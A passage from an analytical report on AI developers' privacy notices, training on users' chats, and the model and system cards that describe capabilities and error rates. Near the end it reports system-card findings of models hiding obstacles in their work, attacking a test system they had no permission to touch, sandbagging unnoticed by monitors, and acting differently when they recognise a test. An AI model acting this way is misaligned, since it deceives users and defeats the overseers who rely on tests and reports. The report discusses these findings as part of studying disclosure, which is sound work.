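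Neither result transfers easily to the clinic. Participants in the online experiment lost nothing by withholding their email address, and the news they read was about other companies. The New York patients learned about the recording they were deciding on, and nearly all of them considered facts of this kind important.

The patients' other answers also suggest that the longer description brought their choices closer to their wishes. Of the 103 patients, 61 did not want the company behind the scribe to receive their data. Only 42 had no objection, so at least 42 of the 84 who accepted the scribe after the brief description had objected to this. Patients could object to sharing their data and still accept the scribe, as at least 15 did even after the longer description. But the brief description is hardly a better guide to what patients want when so many of those who agreed disliked an important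 part of the arrangement.

The patients' worry about the technology also depended on the situation. Most (65) said it would not change how they behaved at a routine examination, but 53 said they would censor themselves when talking about illegal activity. This difference suggests they were probably not panicking about the technology in general. Some doctors were uneasy too, including one who had learned that the company would store transcripts for up to a year and study them to improve its product.

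Brief descriptions can also leave people with regrets. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), a patient who had agreed to an AI scribe wrote to the broadcaster's medical columnist, "in hindsight I feel a little freaked out". Her worry came too late to affect her decision about the visits already recorded.

A hospital that preferred the brief script because more patients consented would be reasoning like Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician, whose reasoning the UK Supreme Court rejected. A doctor can correct a misunderstanding that leads a patient to refuse, but a patient who is never told a fact won't know to ask about it.

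Researchers could separate alarm from judgement more directly by giving some patients specific reassuring facts, such as that the company deletes the audio within a day, and others specific worrying ones. If consent fell equally in both groups, alarm would be the better explanation. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026), 23 of 55 people surveyed at an English fracture clinic said that assurances about data protection would make them more comfortable with an AI scribe, more than chose any other measure. Marreiros and colleagues' participants, however, became more guarded after reading that kind of assurance, though it concerned companies that were not asking them for anything.

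## Privacy notices: what developers say they do with conversations

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have only the developer's privacy notice, and the pages it links to, to find out where that information will go. Researchers who read these notices closely found that leading American developers appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default, and that users would have to search several documents to learn this.

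### Six developers and 28 documents

The most detailed study of these notices is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and three colleagues at Stanford. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market by some estimates. The researchers collected each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the documents it linked to. They also opened new accounts and collected the documents linked from the sign-up screens, chat window and settings. They tagged passages in the resulting 28 documents by hand, mostly using categories from California's privacy law, and checked one another's work.

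They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced after May. OpenAI and Microsoft disclose the practice and explain how to opt out. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its privacy policy does not mention AI training. The finding rests on a notice inside Amazon's Nova chatbot, which warns that the company may review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models".

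When a privacy notice says a company "may" do something with conversations, King and colleagues assume it does unless the company rules the practice out. This is sensible, since a company that never trained on chats would want to say so. But it means they measured what the companies allow themselves to do, and nobody outside the companies can check how much of it they actually do.

California law requires a privacy policy to describe a company's data practices comprehensively. Nearly every company's main policy left out practices that the researchers found on a linked page. To learn how OpenAI used chats, they needed six documents: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages.

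The linked pages were sometimes clearer than the main policy, and users could open some of them directly from the chat window. King and colleagues do not object to such pages as long as the main policy contains the same facts. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the linked pages. A company could therefore change an important fact about training without customers hearing of it.

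### Length, difficulty and hedging

Tao and colleagues covered more companies and asked questions that a computer could mostly answer. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 AI companies in five countries. The policies come from nine of the companies because the researchers excluded Google's and Meta's company-wide policies, which mostly concern other products.

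The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the 2,178-word average for ordinary software in 2019. To measure difficulty, the researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The median in 2025 was 15.74, which corresponds to almost four years of university. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.83 syllables per word would score about the same. The invented company's "We use your content to improve our services" has eight words and 12 syllables, so it scores about 5. A ten-year-old could read it but would not learn how the company uses the content.

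Tao and colleagues measured vagueness by counting the sentences that contained at least one word from a list of hedges, such as "might" or "sometimes". The share in AI developers' policies was 81% in 2023 and 75% in 2025, only slightly above the 72% for ordinary software policies in 2021. Some hedges are also accurate, such as when a company says it might have to hand over data if a court orders it to.

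OpenAI and Mistral have both edited their privacy policies in ways that made commitments weaker or less definite, and few users would have noticed the changes. OpenAI removed "may" from a statement in its European policy that it aggregates personal data, and later put it back. The French developer Mistral promised to use "best practices" to filter personal information out of public data, then changed this to "good practices". In May 2025, Mistral also deleted a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify users' data before training on it.

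Some edits made privacy notices more specific, usually under pressure. About a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for processing data and of how it trained its models.

Companies also seem to copy one another's privacy policies. xAI and Alibaba appear to have adapted Anthropic's clause on feedback that users give through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Shared wording can make policies easier to compare, but a copied clause may not match what the product of the company that copied it does.

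### Five hundred companies

In 2026, Cybernews, a cybersecurity news outlet, graded the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries. Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* reports that 63% did not clearly disclose whether they trained on users' data. About 210 companies (42%) did not address the subject, and about 105 (21%) mentioned it too vaguely to be useful.

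Cybernews also found that 65% of the companies did not make clear how long they kept data. *AI數據隱私警訊* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that 9% did not address retention and 56% used broad phrases, such as keeping data for as long as necessary or for legitimate business purposes. Keeping chats indefinitely is riskier when security is weak, and the companies' average security score was 32 out of 100, according to Orosa's *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100*.

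Some of the 63% of companies that are silent on training may never train on their customers' data, and others may explain their practice on a help page, as OpenAI does, so the figure doesn't measure how many train on chats in secret. Larger companies generally had clearer policies, so the typical user probably sees a better notice than the average company's. Even so, five researchers struggled to find basic facts about the six companies in the Stanford study, which are among the largest.

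### What "improve our services" can cover

In the April 2026 version of its privacy policy for South Korea, OpenAI (2026) writes that it may use people's content "to improve our Services, for example to train the models that power ChatGPT". This is better than the invented company's sentence because it names training. But training is only one example, and a user cannot tell from the sentence who might read her chats or which of her files the company might use.

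Google and OpenAI disclose that human reviewers see some conversations. As of 2025, Google kept reviewed chats for three years, disconnected from the user's account, and other chats for 18 months by default. It asked users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That warning is specific, but someone who wants help with a medical result has to enter it, even if they don't want a reviewer to see it.

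Removing names before review offers limited protection. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying information, and its reporters identified at least one person from the material. Microsoft is the most specific of the six about what it removes before training, listing names, phone numbers, addresses, account identifiers and sensitive personal data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states only that the company takes "steps to reduce" personal information in its training data, which could describe a thorough filter or a very basic one.

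**Files and children.** On uploaded files and users under 18, the companies' documents differed widely in 2025.

| Developer | Training on uploaded files | Training on chats from under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its chatbot notice covers files and images | No stated exclusion |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Did not accept under-18s, but did not verify age |
| Google | May train on them | Only if a user aged 13 to 18 opts in |
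| Meta | Trains on them | No stated exclusion |
| Microsoft | Excludes their contents | Excludes signed-in users under 18 |
| OpenAI | May train on them | No stated exclusion |

Several of these entries are uncertain. The Stanford paper's text includes OpenAI among the companies that may train on files, but its summary table marks OpenAI's position as unspecified. Amazon accepts users from age 13 according to the text, but excludes teenagers according to the table. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, has since summarised OpenAI's American policy as allowing training on both prompts and uploaded files unless the user opts out.

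King and colleagues infer that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats, because these companies allow teenagers to have accounts and do not promise to treat their data differently. The inference is plausible, but it depends on what the companies leave unsaid. A parent would have to make the same guess, though each company could settle the question in one sentence. Google does ask teenagers before training on their chats, but King and colleagues point out that children cannot legally consent to this, so a 14-year-old's agreement may not mean much.

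Anthropic still uses some conversations to improve its models after a user switches training off. According to a clause of its privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, these are conversations that the company's systems flag for safety review or that the user has reported, for example through the feedback buttons. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists the same exceptions and adds that the company may use flagged chats to train models for its safeguards team.

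Anthropic has a fair reason for the safety exception, since otherwise anyone trying to misuse Claude could stop the company from learning from the attempt. It also states both the safety and feedback exceptions plainly. But a user who remembers only that she switched training off won't realize that giving a thumbs-down to a bad answer about her symptoms can allow that chat to be used for training, unless the feedback form reminds her. She also has no obvious way of knowing whether a chat was flagged.

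**Shared chats.** In 2025, people discovered that search engines were listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. These users had in a sense agreed, because they had ticked a box to make the chat "discoverable". But someone sending a draft resignation letter to a friend might tick it without realising that strangers could find the chat through Google. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash and acknowledged that it made accidental sharing too easy. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared Nova chats, with the user's name removed, though the content of a chat may still identify the person who wrote it.

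### The setting that most people leave on

Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 people who used chatbots and similar assistants, in which only 7% had opted out of training. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% is small. Many respondents also misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do.

This is poor evidence that 93% of users are happy for a company to train on their chats. Some surely are, but others won't have known there was a setting, or won't have found it, and some will have assumed it made no difference. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off. The experiments with cookie banners also suggested that a default people seldom change is a poor guide to what they want.

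Developers generally don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer opts in. They could therefore offer consumers the same default, though they would lose a great deal of training data.

### When the terms change after people have agreed

A person who agrees to a privacy notice in January may be using the service under quite different terms by December. In 2026, OpenAI revised its Korean policy on 1 April, its American policy on 30 April and its European policy on 4 June (OpenAI, *Europe privacy policy*, 2026).

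In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it begins using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only by quietly and retroactively amending its terms. The FTC had applied the same principle in a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had collected customers' details under a promise not to share them, then rewrote its policy and rented them out. The 2024 warning was advice and created no new rule, and it mainly concerned data that people had already handed over on different terms.

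Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in, with exceptions such as safety reviews. In August, it announced that it would train on these chats unless users opted out. *Anthropic Privacy Update* (2025) reports that users had until 28 September to decide, a deadline the company later extended to 8 October. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

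Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called this a "quiet change". That seems a little harsh, because Anthropic announced the change publicly, showed existing users a screen about it, and applied it only to new chats and old ones that users resumed. This is quite different from the retroactive amendment that the FTC had in mind. The design of the screen is easier to criticise. It had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, so a person who clicked the button to get back to work agreed to training without deciding whether to allow it.

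Anthropic also describes the setting in two ways. Its help page lists chats that "you choose to allow us" to use, which sounds like opting in, but its privacy policy permits training "unless you opt out". Even careful readers can get the change backwards. A footnote in the Stanford paper describes it as a move from opt-out to opt-in.

**Advertising in ChatGPT.** AI developers' policies used to play down advertising because their products did not depend on it. According to The Keyword, OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on 30 April 2026 to disclose that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares limited identifiers, such as cookie and device IDs, with marketing partners. Marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can turn them off, and do not apply to Plus and Enterprise subscribers.

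*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, reports on a comparison of five AI providers. On ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, personalised advertising is on by default and draws on past chats if the memory feature is also on. All five providers promise in some form not to sell users' data. This promise rules out giving the data to other companies for their own independent commercial use, but it still allows a provider to use someone's chats about debt to decide which advertisements she sees. A user who reads "we do not sell your data" could therefore wrongly conclude that her chats are not used for advertising.

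On 12 August 2026, Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, added a setting that lets broadcasters stop Amazon from training generative AI on their channels. The setting allowed training by default. Eight days later Warren Pandiscia, who had broadcast on Twitch for about ten years, sued both companies in federal court in San Francisco. He alleges breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, and wants to represent a class he believes includes millions of people.

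*Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on a change Twitch made to its terms on the day the setting appeared. Since October 2023, the clause that lets Twitch use people's content had tied that right to "monetizing the Twitch Services". The new version refers to the business of "Twitch and/or its affiliates", which includes Amazon. Pandiscia also alleges that Twitch sent no email and showed no pop-up, so broadcasters learned of the setting from a post by Twitch's support account and from a reporter.

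The old wording helps Pandiscia because it was fairly specific, and it is a strain to read making money from Twitch to include improvements to Amazon's general AI models. But companies sometimes rewrite a clause to spell out what they believe it already allowed, so the change does not prove that the earlier version failed to cover this use.

Twitch's statements so far defend its practices only in part. Its help pages give the mild example of using broadcasters' audio to improve a speech-to-text model that produces captions on Twitch and elsewhere at Amazon. Asked at a 2024 event whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI, Mike Minton, a senior Twitch executive, answered, "Yeah, for sure." He described the work as prototyping, limited by users' trust and by privacy law. In 2026, asked why training was on by default, he replied, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." He also said he did not know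 what Amazon had trained on before the setting existed.

He was probably exaggerating, but the remark undermines any claim that broadcasters agreed by leaving the switch alone. It also fits the 7% figure for chatbots. People mostly keep the default setting, so the company's choice of default largely determines how many people "consent".

The setting has another flaw that better wording wouldn't fix. It belongs to the channel, so the channel's owner decides whether Amazon may train on messages a viewer types in that chat, even if the viewer has switched training off on her own channel. Twitch's help pages explain this quite clearly, but explaining it to viewers is not the same as asking for their consent.

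### Why opting out cannot undo training

Opting out usually affects only future training. According to MPG One's *Does Anthropic train on your data*, Anthropic has stated that once a user switches training off, it will not use her earlier or later chats in future training, but the setting does not affect training runs that have already started or models already released.

This limit comes from how training works. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The company feeds the model a small batch of text, measures how badly it predicts that text, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error:

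new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list showing how the error would change if each weight changed a little. The process repeats a vast number of times with different batches.

Suppose a company includes the user's tax letter in training batch 1,000 of a million. The letter's effect on the model's weights is mixed with that of the other text in the batch, and the changed weights then affect every later update. Even if the company had saved the change it made at batch 1,000, subtracting it from the finished model would not produce the model it would have had without the letter, because every later update would have been different too. The only sure way to get that model is to retrain without the letter from a point before that batch.

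Retraining a large model for one person would be extremely expensive, and thousands of people may opt out every day. The company can instead delete the letter from its stored data, which keeps it out of the next model. It can also train the current model not to repeat personal information, as Anthropic reports doing. But a model trained this way may still contain the information, and researchers have repeatedly got around such safeguards.

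The timing therefore matters more than most notices suggest. If a user uploads the letter in March, training starts in April, and she opts out in May, a model released in June may still have learned from the letter. King and colleagues also note that nobody can practically isolate the effect of a single piece of training data, so she couldn't find out whether the letter made any difference. The model could repeat the letter word for word, though the chance is probably small.

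Regulators can go further than users can. King and colleagues describe how the FTC made the photo app Everalbum, the business formerly called Weight Watchers, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete both the personal data they had used for AI and the algorithms they had built with it. At the time of the Stanford study, the FTC had not ordered this for any large language model. Deleting a small company's face-recognition system is much easier than withdrawing a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, so a user who objects to training is far better off being asked before she uploads anything.

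## Model and system cards: how capabilities and limits are described

Privacy notices describe what a developer does with people's words. Users who want to know how far to trust a model's answers have to read its model card or system card, which few are likely to do. Cards still affect users, because hospitals, regulators and journalists use them to judge models. Since 2018 the longest cards have grown from a page or two to the length of a short book, but they don't make it much easier to find out what a model is for or how often it fails.

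### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Every released model would come with one or two pages on what it was for and how well it worked. Companies were releasing models that worked badly for some people, and the errors came to light only once the models were in use. Commercial face analysis, for example, made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people.

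"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that a model card's section on intended use should name the model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope list was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One example in the paper is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

A card also had to break down test results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. The paper illustrates this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

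The researchers wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They intended the model for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or describing photos to blind people. They ruled out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos had judged only how faces looked. The results by age and gender showed that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not smiling, so anyone planning to use it on older people could quickly see the problem.

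Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its model card to seek a remedy. They also accepted that a card is only as reliable as its writers, and they let companies leave out proprietary information.

It is fairly easy to list the uses a smile detector is not meant for, because it does only one thing. This is harder for a chatbot, which people use for almost anything, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* came out before such models existed. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard form for reporting test results, points out that the original model card template also has no dedicated place for safety tests.

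### One system card from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is about 40,000 words long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than two and a half hours.

The card is clearest about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A regulator or a company's head of security can act on that information, but it is not much use to someone who wants help with a tax letter.

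OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems, and counted how often it caused unintended harm. The default version, which has instructions on when to stop and ask for approval, caused harm 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 4.5% for leaking data. These figures would help a company decide whether to connect Astra to its payment system, but they don't predict how often it would cause harm in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to make the model fail.

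The health chapter reports Astra's results on four versions of HealthBench, a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Astra scored 95.5 out of 100 on one version, 64.7 on the version for clinicians, 58.3 on the main version and 36.6 on the hard version. A salesperson could quote whichever score suited the pitch, and it would be accurate.

None of the scores is the chance of a correct answer. Answers earn points for meeting a list of criteria, which favours long ones, so OpenAI adjusts for length. For the clinicians' version, the formula is:

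adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is measured in characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its raw score of 68.2 by 3.5 points to 64.7. This makes the comparison with Sol, at 60.5, fairer. But a hospital still could not work out how often Astra would give a wrong drug dose, because the chapter does not break the scores down by type of question, language or patient group. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original tests, so a hospital that chose the model in its first 19 days may have relied on wrong numbers.

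A user would have even more trouble finding out how often Astra gets facts wrong. The chapter on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, covers tests on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI reasonably warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone and that readers should not take the results as showing how often the model errs in normal use, but the chapter gives no rate for normal use.

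None of the first nine chapters in OpenAI's contents list has a section on intended use. The table compares those chapters with the sample card for the smile detector.

| What the 2018 proposal asked for | Smile detector | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos | No section |
| Out-of-scope uses | Detecting emotions | No section |
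| Results by group | Error rates by age and gender | Safety results for under-18s |
| Training data | A named public set of celebrity photos | "Diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information |
| Failures | Four kinds of error rate on ordinary test photos | Rates mostly from deliberately difficult tests |

OpenAI sets out banned uses in its usage policy. The closest it comes to stating a model's purpose is often in its publicity. When OpenAI replaced Astra in November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the new Astra as a model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as one "for everyday work", descriptions that together exclude no use.

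OpenAI describes some failures specifically enough for ordinary users to act on. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which means failing to mention an obstacle to the work, such as a missing file. In two tests, the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra. A user who knows this can check that the model opened the file she gave it.

Google's cards are much shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists software engineering and "complex knowledge workflows" among the intended uses, and hallucinations and occasional slowness among the limitations. It refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for acceptable uses, training data and further limitations. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and acceptable uses.

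The Gemini 3.8 Flash card also reports its automated safety test results only as changes from the previous model. Its multilingual safety score is 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, which Google calls a slight regression. Google says most of the extra failures were false alarms or not serious. Without the starting figure, readers cannot tell whether the failure rate went from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. They can't work it out from older cards either, because Google has since changed the tests and warns against comparing the results.

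### How complete cards are

Most cards come from much smaller organisations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Developers filled in the training section most often and rarely completed the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Heavily downloaded models had longer cards.

More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reported a check of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's design, performance measures and the computing power it needs, but only about 60% listed out-of-scope uses. About 20% covered interpretability, meaning how to explain the model's outputs. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the pattern is much the same as in 2024. Developers more often document what engineers need to run a model than what might stop someone using it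 for the wrong job.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be because the index added new questions and scored companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time.

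Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best in the 2025 index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers' interpretation is that these companies wanted to avoid a low score but had little reason to aim for a high one. Business customers can refuse to sign until a supplier answers their questions, which would help explain the difference between the two groups. The scores also partly reflect effort, because companies that prepared their own reports and engaged with the researchers did considerably better.

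Even a reader with plenty of time struggles to spot what a developer has left out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that collects 101,843 test results for 5,816 models. Developers and researchers had reported these results across leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, too inconsistently for readers to reliably compare them or see what was missing. The tool has separate views for researchers and other readers.

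### "May make mistakes" and a guessing rate of 59%

Google writes in the Gemini 3.8 Flash model card that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models", including hallucinations. That is true of every chatbot, so it can't help anyone choose between them or decide when to check an answer.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes something more specific. Its benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a guessing rate:

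guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

The rate excludes correct answers and shows what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The other three rates in the table come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October.

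The chance of a wrong answer is the guessing rate multiplied by the share of questions the model cannot answer correctly. The last two columns show this chance for invented levels of knowledge, which are the same for every model.

| Model and setting | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 hard questions, if it knows 60 | Wrong answers per 100 easier questions, if it knows 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 23.6 | 3.0 |
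| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The same model could therefore make 24 or 3 mistakes per 100 questions, depending on how hard the questions are. A developer can choose whether to publish the alarming figure or the reassuring one, as with the two risks in *Montgomery*.

The models differ in accuracy, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's measure of it. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest makes about six mistakes, while one that answers only 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest makes nearly seven.

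The benchmark may also be a poor match for how a particular person uses a model. It tests a model's recall of facts, but someone who uploads a tax letter has already supplied most of the relevant ones, and a chatbot with web search can look up others. Many people also use a lower effort setting than the one tested, or write in another language. Artificial Analysis (2025) excludes tasks such as coding new features from its criticism of guessing, because an attempt that might fail can still be useful there. Where knowledge matters, the firm suggests choosing a model to suit the task.

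The guessing rate is still far more useful than "may make mistakes". A user who learns that her chatbot makes up an answer more often than it replies that it doesn't know has a reason to look up anything important. A figure for her own kind of task would help her more, such as this invented one: "We asked this model 1,000 questions about tax letters. It gave 30 wrong answers and replied 'I don't know' to 20." Such a test would cost a large company very little.

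A published hallucination rate would need an explanation of how the developer measured it. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement from launch day. Early copies listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. By 5:20 that afternoon, it was listed as 2%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of the performance available to users, and it kept revising the metric afterwards. OpenAI may well have been right to change the numbers, but the revisions show how much an exact percentage depends on the method used to measure it.

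### Cards that arrived late

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". At a safety summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that model cards were "forthcoming", but a week later it still had not published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

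Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, which suggests that the company saw the earlier release as a trial. But people were already using the model, and for those three weeks they had Google's promotional claims without its account of the limits. Google was more prompt with Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the current card for that model to 13 October 2026, the same day that Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced its general release.

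xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card, drawing public criticism from safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and published one about six weeks later. Sometimes a card exists but does not cover the version that people pay extra for. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Precise claims that were wrong

The FTC has acted against companies whose claims about AI went beyond their evidence. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text, because Workado had trained it for academic writing. Workado's claim was more specific than anything in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card's section on limitations, but customers who believed it were worse off.

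Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and other places. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In one school, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. When staff raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false.

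Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which treats the schools' agreement much as a court would treat consent based on false information. Cancelling a contract does little for a student who has already been stabbed, and the students who walked through the scanners had not agreed to anything.

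Similar cases would be hard to bring against a developer that makes no specific promises, because a warning that a model "may make mistakes" is never false, and an error rate that was never published cannot be challenged as inaccurate. Like the American privacy cases, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, unless someone else requires or measures the error rate.

### Why developers hold back

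In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", two of the usual reasons for leaving out such details. The safety reason has since become stronger. If a model can break into well-protected systems, a detailed account of the prompts that got past its safeguards would help attackers.

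Competition is a weaker reason for withholding error rates than for withholding training methods, because a rival cannot copy a model by learning that it gets 3% of tax questions wrong. Developers may worry more that customers will see their honest 3% error rate and choose a competitor that publishes none. This is a serious problem for the first company to publish, but it disappears if every company has to publish or an outside firm tests them all.

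Fast release cycles also limit testing. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 11 weeks, and companies prefer to spend their time on the next model rather than test the current one for every foreseeable use. Google often refers readers to earlier cards, which saves work and avoids needless repetition if little has changed, but readers have to trust that little has changed. In its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google concludes that the model is unlikely to have reached any of the company's danger thresholds, based largely on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

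### What developers do not know at release

Even a developer that wants to disclose everything can report only the failures it has looked for. OpenAI built one of Astra's tests after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which arose from work by OpenAI's models on hacking exercises. In the test, a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden code, which is extremely difficult. OpenAI also hid a code in the surrounding test system, which the model has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of the hardest cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI could not have reported a figure for this behaviour before the incident, because the test did not exist.

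A result of zero also says less than it seems to. If a model would fail with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. A developer that sees no failures in 300 tests can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 1%, and at that rate a model used by millions of people would still fail often. That confidence also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that a zero on the forbidden-system test does not prove the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

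Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in some tests, it did so without the monitors noticing, though this is weaker evidence than if it had done so without instruction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The GPT-6.2 card, discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor. A low rate of bad behaviour in a card may therefore partly reflect how the model behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

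On Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, ignorance of this kind does not make an agreement invalid, provided the developer is open about what it doesn't know. OpenAI does disclose what it doesn't know, in a document that takes more than two and a half hours to read. OpenAI also learns more after release, and it added six entries to the Astra card's change log in the first month, including the one about the health scores. A surgeon who found out before an operation that she had given a patient the wrong figures would have to correct them. A hospital that chose Astra on 4 September would have had to reopen the card to learn about the change to the health scores, unless OpenAI told it directly.

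## Usage policies and consumer terms: what users are told the product is for

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has no section on what the model is for, and a user wouldn't find the answer in the contract she accepts either. Consumer terms and usage policies describe at length what people must not do with a chatbot, and OpenAI has relied on those rules in court after a teenager's death.

### Six contracts and 59 questions

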